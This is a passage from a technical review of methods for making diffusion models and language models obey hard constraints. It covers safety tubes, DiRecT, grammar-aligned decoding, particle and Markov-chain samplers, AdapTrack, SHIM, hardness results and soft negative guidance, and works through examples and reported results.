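where the allowance $r$ starts at $\max(0, -h(x_T))$, the size of the violation in the initial noise $x_T$, and falls to zero by the end. They call the resulting shrinking set a safety tube. In the rug example $r$ starts at 0.75. If it falls at a constant rate, the sample has to keep off a disc whose radius is 0.5 metres at the start, 0.79 halfway through and 1 at the end.

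Their theorem uses the same induction as the one for barrier functions. The starting sample satisfies $\tilde h \ge 0$ by construction. If every step then satisfies $\tilde h(\text{next}) \ge (1-a)\,\tilde h(\text{now})$, the last sample also satisfies $\tilde h \ge 0$, and by then $\tilde h$ equals $h$. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the allowed set. It also holds for every draw of the noise, because the computer generates the noise before choosing the correction and can take its value into account, which isn't possible for disturbances to a physical robot, such as gusts of wind.

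The theorem does not say how to find a step that satisfies the condition, which can be difficult if $h$ is complicated. The implementation therefore replaces $h$ by its tangent at the current sample. If $d$ is the amount by which the tangent's prediction for the proposed step falls short of the required value, the smallest correction has a closed form:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{proposed}} + \max(0, d)\,\frac{\nabla h(x)}{\|\nabla h(x)\|^2}.$$

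On the rug, with the plain barrier and $a = 0.5$, the gradient at 1.2 is 2.4. The tangent approximation gives a barrier value of $0.44 - 2.4 \times 0.3 = -0.28$ after the proposed step, which is 0.50 below the required 0.22. Dividing 0.50 by 2.4 gives a correction of 0.208, so the point moves to 1.108, compared with 1.105 under the exact correction.

Here the error is on the safe side, because this $h$ curves upwards and so lies above its tangent. For a rule that keeps the point inside a disc, $h = 1 - |x|^2$ curves downwards and the error is on the unsafe side. With $a = 1$, a point at 0.8 and a proposal of 1.2, the exact condition stops the point at 1.0, but the tangent formula lets it reach 1.025, outside the disc. The barriers in the paper's image and robot experiments also curve downwards. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the error accumulated over a whole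 run, and they rely on small steps and a safety margin to compensate for it.

One of the paper's experiments shows how far the implementation can depart from the theorem. A diffusion model generated ten-second trajectories of the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, and the constraint required the trajectories to satisfy the equations to within an average squared error of 0.001. Under the stated settings, the barrier starts at a margin of 0.1 and may shrink by at most 0.5 per cent in each of 100 steps, so it would have to end at 0.06 or more. Its highest possible value is the tolerance, 0.001, so the run must break the theorem's condition somewhere. The corrected trajectory nevertheless followed the true solution closely, while the unrestricted one had the typical butterfly shape but diverged from that solution. The paper reports no violations in the finished samples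 of any experiment, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain this result.

### Early and late corrections

The argument for a loose start is that early corrections disturb the sample less. Gadginmath and colleagues support it with a bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and the unrestricted outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, p) \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \frac{\|u_k\|^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta t.$$

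Here $u_k$ is the correction at step $k$, $g_k$ is the strength of the noise and $\Delta t$ is the step size. In the formula, the same push adds less divergence when the noise is strong. The proof compares two bell curves that differ only by a shift, which would be right if the software chose $u_k$ before it saw the noise. But it chooses $u_k$ afterwards, and moves every draw that breaks the tangent condition onto the plane where that condition holds with equality. The unrestricted step gives this plane zero probability, so the divergence between the two steps is infinite whenever a correction has a positive chance of occurring. The formula is still a reasonable guide to when a push does least damage, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the damage.

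The experiments partly support the argument. In the Lorenz run, nearly all of the correction came in the first 40 per cent of denoising. In another test, an image model trained on bedrooms had to draw a particular window in a set place, with a separate barrier for every pixel of the window. Switching the corrections off for the last 5 per cent of denoising made no visible difference. When they were off for the last 30 per cent, the thin bars across the glass disappeared. When they were off for the last 60 per cent, only a dark frame remained, and when they covered just the first 10 per cent, the model drew a headboard instead. The test used a single random seed, but it suggests that early corrections can determine the window's position, while an exact match needs corrections almost to the end.

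To assess image quality, Gadginmath and colleagues generated 500 bedroom images with each of four tightening schedules and compared them with 500 unrestricted images, excluding the window from the comparison.

| Schedule | Largest tangent error | FID | KID | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | – | – | – | 7.35 |
| Constant rate | 7.42 | 47.09 | 0.0101 | 6.62 |
| Slightly faster at the start | 10.04 | 47.22 | 0.0103 | 6.64 |
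| Much faster at the start | 5.81 | 47.22 | 0.0104 | 6.66 |
| Faster at the end (as labelled in the paper) | 22.69 | 47.20 | 0.0104 | 6.65 |

The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different images, so the constraint reduced diversity by about a tenth. The paper attributes this to the shared window, since every image now has to show a room that suits it. That is plausible, because the conditional target would lose diversity for the same reason, but the experiment cannot separate this loss from damage by the corrections. The FID values are hard to interpret because, with only 500 images in each set, FID is well above zero even when both sets come from the same model, and the paper does not report that baseline. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of image features without this bias and should be close to zero for identical distributions. It was about 0.010,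 with a reported uncertainty of 0.002, so the constraint did change the rest of the picture somewhat. The choice of schedule affected the tangent error but had almost no effect on quality.

The comparison with projection consists of pictures. When the lower third of a bedroom had to be dark, projection produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the tube produced dark furniture. In another test, the model could draw either of two windows but nothing halfway between them. Different seeds produced different windows, which shows that the method can handle an allowed set made of separate pieces.

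Correcting samples as they formed had little downside for a robot policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The constraint limited how jerky each sequence of commands could be. Over 100 episodes, the unrestricted policy exceeded the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected one never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92, and the time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. This constraint applies directly to the commands the policy generates. Enforcing a rule about where the robot goes would also require a model of how commands turn into movement.

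The method failed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which denoises a compressed code and then decodes it into an image. A distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder not being invertible, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Their barrier measured the decoded image, so if it had been positive at the end, the image would have satisfied the constraint whether or not the decoder was invertible. Either no code decodes to the required window closely enough, or the tangent steps did not reach one.

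### Correcting only the predicted result

All of these methods measure $h$ on the noisy sample, which Giaretta and colleagues argue is the wrong place. A noisy sample, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, is a shrunken copy of the result plus noise. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and a route point will finish 1.2 metres from the centre of the rug. Its noisy versions cluster around 0.6 metres, well inside the disc, although the finished point will be outside it. Projection would push such a sample out to 1.0 metres, where the noisy versions of a point at 2 metres cluster.

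Giaretta's group therefore states the problem in terms of the finished sample $X_0$ alone. Let $u_t$ be the push added to the denoising process at time $t$ and let $C$ be an optional cost, such as the length of the path. The aim is

$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda C(X_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt\Big] \quad \text{subject to } X_0 \in S.$$

The integral adds up the squared pushes, and its expected value, including the factor of one half, equals the KL divergence between the steered and the unsteered denoising processes. The solution would satisfy the constraint while disturbing the model as little as possible. Finding it exactly would mean planning through every remaining pass of the neural network for every possible draw of the noise. Their method, DiRecT, looks only one step ahead and uses Tweedie's formula to predict the rest. At each denoising step the algorithm does the following:

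1. Take an ordinary denoising step with fresh noise, which gives a proposal $\bar x$.
2. Use Tweedie's formula to predict the finished plan $\tilde x_0$ from the proposal.
3. Find the allowed plan $\hat x_0$ that minimises $\lambda C(\hat x_0) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2g^2\Delta t}\|\hat x_0 - \tilde x_0\|^2$.
4. Move the noisy sample to $\bar x + \alpha(\hat x_0 - \tilde x_0)$ and continue.

After the last step, the algorithm returns $\hat x_0$. If there is no extra cost, step 3 is a projection of the predicted plan. If the predicted distance is 1.2 metres, the algorithm changes nothing, even if the noisy sample is at 0.6. If the predicted distance is 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.5$, it corrects the prediction to 1.0 and moves the noisy sample by half the difference, 0.05.

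The factor $\alpha$ in step 4 comes from another approximation. Moving the prediction to a chosen place would require inverting the network, and Giaretta's group replaces the inversion with a single step of an iterative scheme. None of these shortcuts affects compliance, because the returned plan is allowed as long as the solver finds an allowed plan in the last round. This guarantee is no stronger than projection's, so the case for DiRecT depends on the quality of its plans.

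The paper describes the constraint as applying only to the final sample, but step 3 applies it to a prediction in every round. Early predictions are averages of the likely routes and may cross the rug even when none of those routes does, so the algorithm can make corrections that no likely route needs. In the maze experiments, the algorithm starts correcting only in the second half of denoising, which reduces the problem.

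### Should a noisy sample obey the constraint?

Gadginmath and colleagues and Giaretta's group agree that forcing noise into the final allowed set does harm, but they disagree about the remedy. Gadginmath's group uses a tube, a condition on every noisy sample that is loose at first, and counts it as an advantage that the condition holds at each step. Giaretta's group objects that relaxed schemes in general still restrict the denoising path and need careful tuning.

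Their main evidence comes from Maze2D, a simulated ball maze. Each method produced 100 plans of 384 steps, and a simple controller then steered the ball along each plan. The main measure, the safety rate, is the share of *executed* runs without a collision. The appendix also gives the share of plans that were collision-free before execution. The table shows both, along with the time needed to generate a plan. "Broad" and "narrow" are two arrangements of the obstacles.

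| Method | Broad: safe plans | Broad: safe runs | Broad: seconds | Narrow: safe plans | Narrow: safe runs | Narrow: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted planner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 1.00 | 0.22 | 46 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 113 |
| Constrained Diffusers, primal-dual | 1.00 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Constrained Diffusers, augmented Lagrangian | 0.00 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 |
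| SafeDiffuser, standard | 1.00 | 0.04 | 149 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 510 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 1.00 | 0.52 | 487 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1,424 |
| DiRecT | 1.00 | 0.97 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 98 |

In the broad maze, every plan from projection and SafeDiffuser avoided the obstacles, but runs failed because the ball could not follow the plans. Giaretta and colleagues show plans from these earlier methods that run straight through the maze's own walls. The constraint did not cover those walls, but the planner had learned to avoid them. The corrections had pushed the plans so far from the training data that they no longer reflected what the planner had learned. DiRecT preserved this learned behavior, with an average task score of 1.50, compared with 1.60 for the unrestricted planner and 1.12 for projection.

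In the narrow maze, projection had a higher share of safe runs than of safe plans. Its average task score there was only 0.16, so many of these runs were probably safe because the ball got stuck before it reached an obstacle. The relaxed version of SafeDiffuser, which tolerates early violations, did much better than the standard one in both mazes, as one would expect if enforcing the constraints strictly on noisy samples causes the trouble.

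The authors tested their own method and adapted the competing methods to a setting they were not designed for. Besides avoiding obstacles, every plan had to satisfy a linear model of the ball's motion exactly at each step. This constraint links all 384 steps, and random noise is nowhere near satisfying it, so it is about the hardest case for a method that corrects noisy samples. SafeDiffuser and Constrained Diffusers also ran with rescaled settings and 256 denoising steps. The comparison with projection is the best controlled, because both methods used 32 denoising steps and the same solver, and both applied corrections only in the second half of denoising.

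The gap between projection and DiRecT shrinks when the constraint is easier. On a robot arm that had to pass between pillars, with plans of only 16 steps, projection was safe in 77 per cent of 100 runs and DiRecT in all 100. In the block-pushing task with a speed limit, both satisfied the limit every time. Projection scored 0.89 to 0.90 on the task and DiRecT scored 0.91 to 0.92, a small difference given how much individual runs varied. A speed limit applies to one step at a time and its allowed set has no holes, so projecting a noisy sample does little harm.

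Projecting the finished sample once is sometimes enough, but correction during denoising is worth the extra computation when the constraint is tight and links many parts of the sample. Giaretta and colleagues also planned routes for fleets of robots that must not collide, and included a version that generates the routes freely and projects them once at the end. On a map with a single central block, with eight robots and the most generous speed limit, 99.8 per cent of these routes were allowed, against 100 per cent for DiRecT, and the computation took about 5 seconds instead of 54. With twenty robots and the strictest limit, the single projection produced almost no allowed routes, while 95 per cent of DiRecT's routes were allowed.

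Neither group tested the other's method, so it remains open whether a tightening tube or a corrected prediction works better. The tube needs much less computation in its own experiments, adding about 13 per cent to the time for an image. But its one-line formula handles only a single inequality, or many that each concern a separate pixel. For the maze, with its obstacles and equations of motion linking hundreds of steps, the tube would need a solver in every round, as DiRecT does.

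## The case for keeping the model's own probabilities

An output can obey a rule and still be one the unrestricted model would almost never produce. In the maze experiments, projection returned plans that avoided the obstacles but ran through the maze's own walls. Masking can fail similarly.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A code model has to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. It gives a probability of 57.44 per cent to `matrix_rank`, which this version lacks, 19.21 per cent to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20 per cent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. A mask that permits only existing functions raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70 per cent, so the program will probably obey the rule but compute the wrong thing. The conditional target would keep the correct function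 about 96 times as likely as the wrong one.

### How masking distorts the distribution

Özgü and colleagues show the problem in a small example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model writes strings of five bits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The rule is that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0. This leaves 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 were equally likely before the rule, so the conditional target gives each a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

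Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. The mask permits either 0 or 1 as the first bit, because each has at least one allowed completion. Half of the runs therefore start with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros. Each of the other 16 allowed strings has a probability of 1/32.

Let $c(x_{\le i})$ be the probability that masking ignores, namely that the unrestricted model would end with an allowed output if it continued from the prefix $x_{\le i}$. Bayes' rule then gives the next-token probabilities of the conditional target:

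$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{allowed}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\frac{c(x_{\le i})}{c(x_{<i})}.$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* identifies this as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. In the example, $c$ is 17/32 at the start, 1 after a first 1, and 1/16 after a first 0, since the next four bits must then all be 0. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{16} \big/ \frac{17}{32} = \frac{1}{17}$. Masking replaces every positive $c$ with 1, including the 1/16 after a first 0.

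The error builds up over the steps. If $K_i$ is the probability that the mask leaves in place at step $i$ before rescaling, masking produces a complete output $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n}.$$

For 00000, $K_1$ is 1 and the other four are 1/2, which multiplies the original probability of 1/32 by 16. For a string that starts with 1, the mask removes nothing and the probability stays at 1/32. The more probability the mask removes while an output is being generated, the more it inflates that output's probability. After the code model had written `matrix_`, it gave `rank` a 99.59 per cent probability of coming next. The mask removed `rank` and passed almost all of its probability to `power`.

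The household robot would have the same problem. Its policy chose the bedroom route with probability 0.6, the corridor with 0.3 and the balcony with 0.1. If the bedroom and balcony routes both begin with a left turn, the robot turns left in 70 per cent of runs. The mask allows the turn but then blocks the bedroom, so all of these runs cross the balcony. Under the conditional target, only 25 per cent of all runs would cross it.

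Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90 per cent of the time without a mask. With a mask for the five-bit grammar, only 30 per cent of its strings ended in 1, although the grammar permits eight such strings.

### Drawing again and remembering the failures

Rejection sampling needs about 1.9 draws on average (32/17) in the five-bit example, but many more when the model's outputs rarely satisfy the constraint. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 fit the required grammar.

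Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the conditional target under a grammar *grammar-aligned decoding*. Their algorithm, ASAp, learns from each sample where the allowed probability lies. It starts as plain masking, with an estimate $\hat c = 1$ for every completable prefix. After each sample, it works backwards through the prefixes it visited and updates

$$\hat c(x_{\le i}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{\le i})\,\hat c(x_{\le i} v).$$

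If the first sample is 00000, the estimates for 0000, 000 and 0 become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The next sample then starts with 0 with probability 1/17, which is the correct value. Park's group proves that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. But the first sample comes from ordinary masking, so the method doesn't help a user who needs only one output.

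Real grammars have far more branches. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp has to discover each error before it can exclude it, which makes it about as slow as rejection sampling when errors are numerous. Until ASAp has found them all, its distribution can be even less accurate than masking's. Suppose two first tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each leads to an allowed output 1 per cent of the time. Masking chooses between them in the correct proportions. Once ASAp has explored the first branch but not the second, it weights them at 0.009 and 0.1, so it picks the second 92 per cent of the time instead of the correct 10 per cent.

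Park and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on 15 problems that required small string-handling programs, 15 that required formulas over 4-bit numbers (bit vectors), and 6 that required parse trees of English sentences. They drew 2,000 samples per problem with masking and another 2,000 with ASAp, then compared the samples' expected values with the model's own. The summed squared error was lower with ASAp than with masking on the string problems (1.242 versus 2.259) and the bit-vector problems (0.802 versus 1.852), but higher on the parsing problems (0.159 versus 0.109). On some problems ASAp had barely converged after 2,000 samples.

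ASAp and masking solved nearly the same set of programming problems. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. Park's group expects ASAp to help when the model has learned how to solve the task. If it hasn't, a sampler that preserves the model's probabilities also reproduces its mistakes.

### Weighted particles and Markov chains

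Another approach lets masking generate the samples and corrects their frequencies afterwards. The target is proportional to $p(x)$ and masking samples from $q(x)$, so each finished output needs the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n.$$

The string 00000 gets a weight of 1/16, and every other allowed string gets 1. *Sequential Monte Carlo* applies these weights during generation. It extends several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and multiplies each particle's weight by $K_i$ at every step. Occasionally it redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones. Özgü and colleagues cite SMC Steering, a 2023 method, as the version for language models.

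Every particle that finishes is an allowed output, and the distribution approaches the target as the number of particles grows. With ten particles and one weighted draw at the end, 00000 would appear about 7.2 per cent of the time, close to the correct 5.9 per cent, but this requires ten generations. The weights reflect only the probability that the mask has already removed. If most of a particle's likely continuations are forbidden later on, its weight doesn't fall until the mask removes them, and with few particles, all of them may reach such a point.

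Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain, which improves one complete output step by step. The chain starts from a masked sample $x$. At each step, it cuts the sample at a random position, regenerates the rest with masking to get a proposal $y$, and accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y)\,q(x \mid y)}{p(x)\,q(y \mid x)}\right\},$$

where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $y$ from $x$. If the chain rejects the proposal, it keeps $x$. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and its advantage is that the unknown total $Z$ cancels out of the fraction. The chain can stop at any time with an allowed output, and the distance to the target never grows from one step to the next. The proof requires only that the chain sometimes regenerates the whole output.

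In a variant called Restart, it always does so, and the fraction reduces to $w(y)/w(x)$. In the five-bit example, the chain always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after one step, 6.9 after five and 5.9 after ten.

Anaya Gonzalez's group tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on Park's problems. After ten steps, the KL divergence on the bit-vector problems was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking and 4.0 to 8.7 times lower than with ASAp, depending on the variant. The best variant, Restart, is equivalent to drawing masked samples and choosing among them by weight, so its result also supports the particle approach. However, the group estimated the divergence from 100 runs per problem. With so few samples from so many possible outputs, the estimate mostly reflects how likely the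 sampled outputs are, and is a weaker measure of whether their frequencies are right.

A second experiment tested whether the generated outputs were useful for fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding software many altered versions of some initial inputs. Fuzzers benefit from inputs that are both valid and varied. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 initial inputs with each method and ran a fuzzer for an hour, five times. On SQLite, the fuzzer reached 28.26 per cent of the code branches with masked inputs, 29.91 per cent with ASAp and 33.70 per cent with the best Markov-chain variant. On an XML parser, the figures were 10.67, 11.1 and 12.81 per cent. But among the Markov-chain variants, those closer to the target reached slightly fewer branches, so faithfulness to the model may not fully explain the gain.

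### Going back to an earlier choice

AdapTrack can go back and replace earlier tokens, much as a programmer who finds that `matrix_rank` no longer exists would delete `matrix_` and start the name again. It uses the same kind of estimates as ASAp but updates them after every token. If an update lowers the probability of an earlier token from $r$ to $r'$, the algorithm keeps that token with probability $r'/r$ and otherwise replaces it. In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` drops from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent once the mask has ruled out `rank`, so the algorithm keeps `matrix` less than 1 per cent of the time.

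In the five-bit example, suppose the model starts with 0. The mask then removes the 1 at the second position, which lowers the estimated probability of the first 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. The following positions lower it to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. The probability that the run starts with 0 and survives every check is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac35 \cdot \frac59 \cdot \frac{9}{17} = \frac{1}{17}.$$

AdapTrack therefore gets this example right in a single run, whereas ASAp needs an earlier sample to learn from. Li and colleagues prove that every returned output is valid and that the outputs explored during a run have the correct relative probabilities. The theorem does not cover outputs in branches the run never explored.

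Their main test used 419 functions from the TensorFlow library that have longer names in version 2 than in version 1. The code given to the model did not indicate which version was installed, but the mask contained the correct list of names. A second test used 1,000 real files from GitHub, and a third used the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP in TypeScript, with a mask that enforces correct types. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B.

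| Task | Unrestricted | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, version 1 names | 61.58 | 66.11 | 80.19 |
| TensorFlow, version 2 names | 7.16 | 18.38 | 54.89 |
| Real files from GitHub | 21.70 | 35.60 | 49.30 |
| HumanEval | 65.41 | 64.15 | 69.18 |
| MBPP | 66.92 | 66.67 | 70.77 |

The version 2 task is close to the worst case for masking, because the model's most probable name is usually forbidden and the correct one begins differently. On ordinary programming tasks, the advantage was 4 to 5 points for this model and smaller for some others. CodeLlama 7B scored slightly higher on MBPP without restriction than with AdapTrack, which Li's group attributes to limitations of the type checker.

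AdapTrack called the language model about 20 per cent more often than masking on the version 1 task and about 60 per cent more often on version 2. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit. On Park's problems and the five-bit example, with Mistral 7B, AdapTrack's average KL divergence from the unrestricted model was 9.97, compared with 11.46 for masking and 11.90 for ASAp. All three figures include the same unknown constant, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

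### Learning the correction in advance

All of these samplers repeat their extra work for every request. SHIM, from Özgü's group, instead trains a small model once for each grammar to predict $c$. The small model uses information that masking software already tracks: the parser state, how much of the current symbol the language model has written, and the candidate token. It is trained on 1,000 outputs of the unrestricted language model, each labelled valid or invalid. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the predicted chance of success and rescales. In the five-bit example, it would have to learn the factors 1/16 and 1 for the first step.

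The mask stays in place, so the outputs remain valid, but the distribution is not guaranteed to converge to the target. The language model may continue two prefixes very differently even when they share a parser state, and SHIM cannot distinguish between such prefixes.

Özgü and colleagues tested two versions, a small neural network and a logistic regression, on 14 bit-vector grammars with Mistral 7B. They limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because it requires so much computation.

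| | Masking | ASAp | SHIM, neural network | SHIM, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence from the target | 0.165 | 0.351 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Seconds per output | 2.97 | 16.62 | 3.64 | 2.52 |

The regression ran faster than plain masking, probably because its outputs were shorter. ASAp was further from the target than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, and Anaya Gonzalez's group also found it worse than masking after 100 samples on SQLite. Both results fit the earlier example in which the sampler has explored only one of two branches.

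On four database queries, the regression came closer to the target than masking on three but did worse on the fourth, which joined two tables. SHIM also needs the unrestricted model to produce some valid outputs to learn from. If one output in 1,000 is valid, the training set will contain about one success. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself under the mask.

### Why there is no cheap exact method

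The quantity $c$ is hard to compute even for simple rules. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of requiring a text to end in the word "love". Computing the probability that a text does so requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that could come before the word, and their number grows exponentially with length. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about sentences ending in "dog".

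Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that the difficulty is fundamental. They construct a model that first writes $m$ random bits, which stand for the true and false values of the variables in a logical formula. If these values make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. The rule requires an output of exactly $m+1$ tokens, including the end token. The probability of obeying it is

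$$Z = \frac{\text{number of assignments that make the formula true}}{2^m},$$

so anyone who could compute $Z$ exactly could also count these assignments. That counting problem is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for it. A similar construction shows that finding the single most probable output is NP-hard. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient autoregressive model can in general produce exactly the outputs of another model that pass a given filter.

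These are worst-case results about models built to be difficult, and they leave room for good approximations. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) cites a 1989 theorem by Sinclair and Jerrum showing that, for a broad class of problems, approximate counts are enough for approximately correct sampling. Pachet and Roy also list some cases that are easy to solve exactly, namely rules that fix only the beginning of a text, and automaton rules applied to a model with a small, finite memory. Large language models don't fit the second case, because each prediction may depend on the whole preceding text.

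Diffusion language models are easier to constrain within one denoising step, because the network predicts the missing tokens independently of each other, given the current noisy text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* uses this independence to sample exactly. But the prediction at one step only approximates the distribution that the model produces over many steps. The hardness result also still applies in general, because a diffusion model that fills in one token at a time from left to right is an autoregressive model. For images and robot paths, the exact correction adds $\nabla \log P(\text{allowed} \mid x_t)$ to the score, and this probability depends on all the possible outcomes of the remaining denoising steps.

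A process verifier, which decides whether a partial output can still be completed into an allowed one, makes it much easier to find *some* allowed output. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies such verifiers. Suppose a model writes $D$ random bits and only the string of all zeros is allowed. On average, rejection sampling needs $2^D D$ calls to the model, while checking every bit and redrawing the bad ones needs $2D$. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

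Without a verifier to check partial outputs, finding an allowed output can be NP-hard even if the model is uniform and finished outputs are easy to check. Botta and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem, in which the chosen numbers must add up to a given total. Verifying is just as hard in that case, since it requires deciding whether a partial choice can still reach the total. For a grammar, the check takes little compute. Even a perfect verifier does not by itself produce the model's distribution conditioned on the output being allowed, because redrawing bad tokens one at a time gives the same distribution as masking them.

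### The reply of those who mask

Masking needs one pass through the model and no training. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) stresses that masking works with any decoding method and any autoregressive model whose next-token probabilities are available. Many users also don't care how often each valid output appears. Botta's group notes that someone who wants a mathematical proof or a working program usually needs only one good sample. A program that reads the model's output needs valid JSON, but the relative probabilities of two valid answers may not matter.

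This reply is strongest when the unrestricted model already complies most of the time. Every $K_i$ is at most 1, so masking never makes an allowed output less likely. If no run gets stuck, masking therefore misplaces at most $1-Z$ of the total probability, which is at most one percentage point for a model that complies 99 per cent of the time. Rejection sampling from the same model needs only about 1.01 draws per output. The choice between masking and exact sampling therefore matters mainly when compliance is rare, because the distortion from masking can then be large and exact sampling takes a lot of compute.

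The reply is weaker when the distortion changes the answer itself. The user who got `matrix_power` wanted only one sample, and that sample was valid but useless. AdapTrack's results suggest that moderate extra computation can prevent many such errors when the forbidden options share their first tokens with bad alternatives.

For a robot, the choice of remedy also depends on when it moves. Rejection, Markov chains and backtracking all discard work, which only wastes time while the robot is still planning. Once the robot has turned left towards the balcony, resampling cannot undo the turn. A policy that acts after every token must therefore estimate $c$ before the turn, either with a learned predictor like SHIM's or by simulating the possible routes.

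## The case for soft guidance away from the forbidden region

Violence in pictures has no clear boundary, unlike a bedroom doorway, where software can measure whether the robot has crossed. A photograph of surgery, a painting of a battle and a still from a horror film may all show blood, and people disagree about which of them an image generator should be allowed to make. Toxic text raises the same difficulty. Supporters of soft guidance therefore push each sample away from the forbidden region by degrees, ideally harder the more it resembles forbidden material, aiming for something like the soft target $p_\lambda$.

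### From classifiers to negative prompts

Guidance began as a way to get more of something. Classifier guidance, whose history *SafeCFG* (2024) summarises, uses a second network to estimate $p(c \mid x_t)$, the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ belongs to class $c$. It then adds a multiple of the gradient to the score:

$$\tilde s(x_t) = s(x_t) + \omega\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t).$$

Classifier-free guidance does without the second network. It runs the same model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Write $E(x_t)$ for the model's prediction of the finished image and $E(x_t, c)$ for its prediction given prompt $c$. The sampler uses $E(x_t) + \lambda\,(E(x_t, c) - E(x_t))$. A negative prompt $c_-$ names what the picture should not contain, and the usual formula subtracts its prediction:

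$$E(x_t) + \lambda\,\big(E(x_t, c_+) - E(x_t, c_-)\big).$$

The weakness is that $\lambda$ is fixed. *SafeCFG* objects that a harmless picture gets the same push as a harmful one, which degrades the harmless one. The correct strength follows from the exact correction for diffusion models, which adds $\nabla \log P(\text{allowed} \mid x_t)$ to the score. If $w$ is the probability that the noisy sample will turn out forbidden, then

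$$\nabla \log (1-w) = -\frac{w}{1-w}\,\nabla \log w.$$

The right side is the classifier guidance gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by the odds that the sample is forbidden. At $w = 0.01$ the push should be almost nothing, and at $w = 0.9$ it should be nine times the gradient. A fixed scale replaces all these odds with one constant.

### The safe denoiser

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, state the same correction in terms of predicted images, which makes it possible to describe the forbidden region by examples. Some of the clean images that the model's prediction averages over are safe and some are unsafe, so the prediction splits into two parts:

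$$E_{\text{model}} = (1-w)\,E_{\text{safe}} + w\,E_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Solving for the safe part gives

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{model}} + \beta\,(E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Suppose that images are single numbers, with all safe data at $-1$ and all unsafe data at $+1$. If $w = 0.2$, the model predicts $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.6$. The correct strength is $\beta = 0.25$, and the formula returns $-0.6 + 0.25 \times (-1.6) = -1$, where the safe data are. A fixed $\beta$ of 1 returns $-2.2$, where there are no data, which for an image would mean artefacts. A fixed strength can also be too weak. At $w = 0.8$ the model predicts 0.6, and a $\beta$ of 0.25 lowers that only to 0.5, while the correct value of 4 again returns $-1$.

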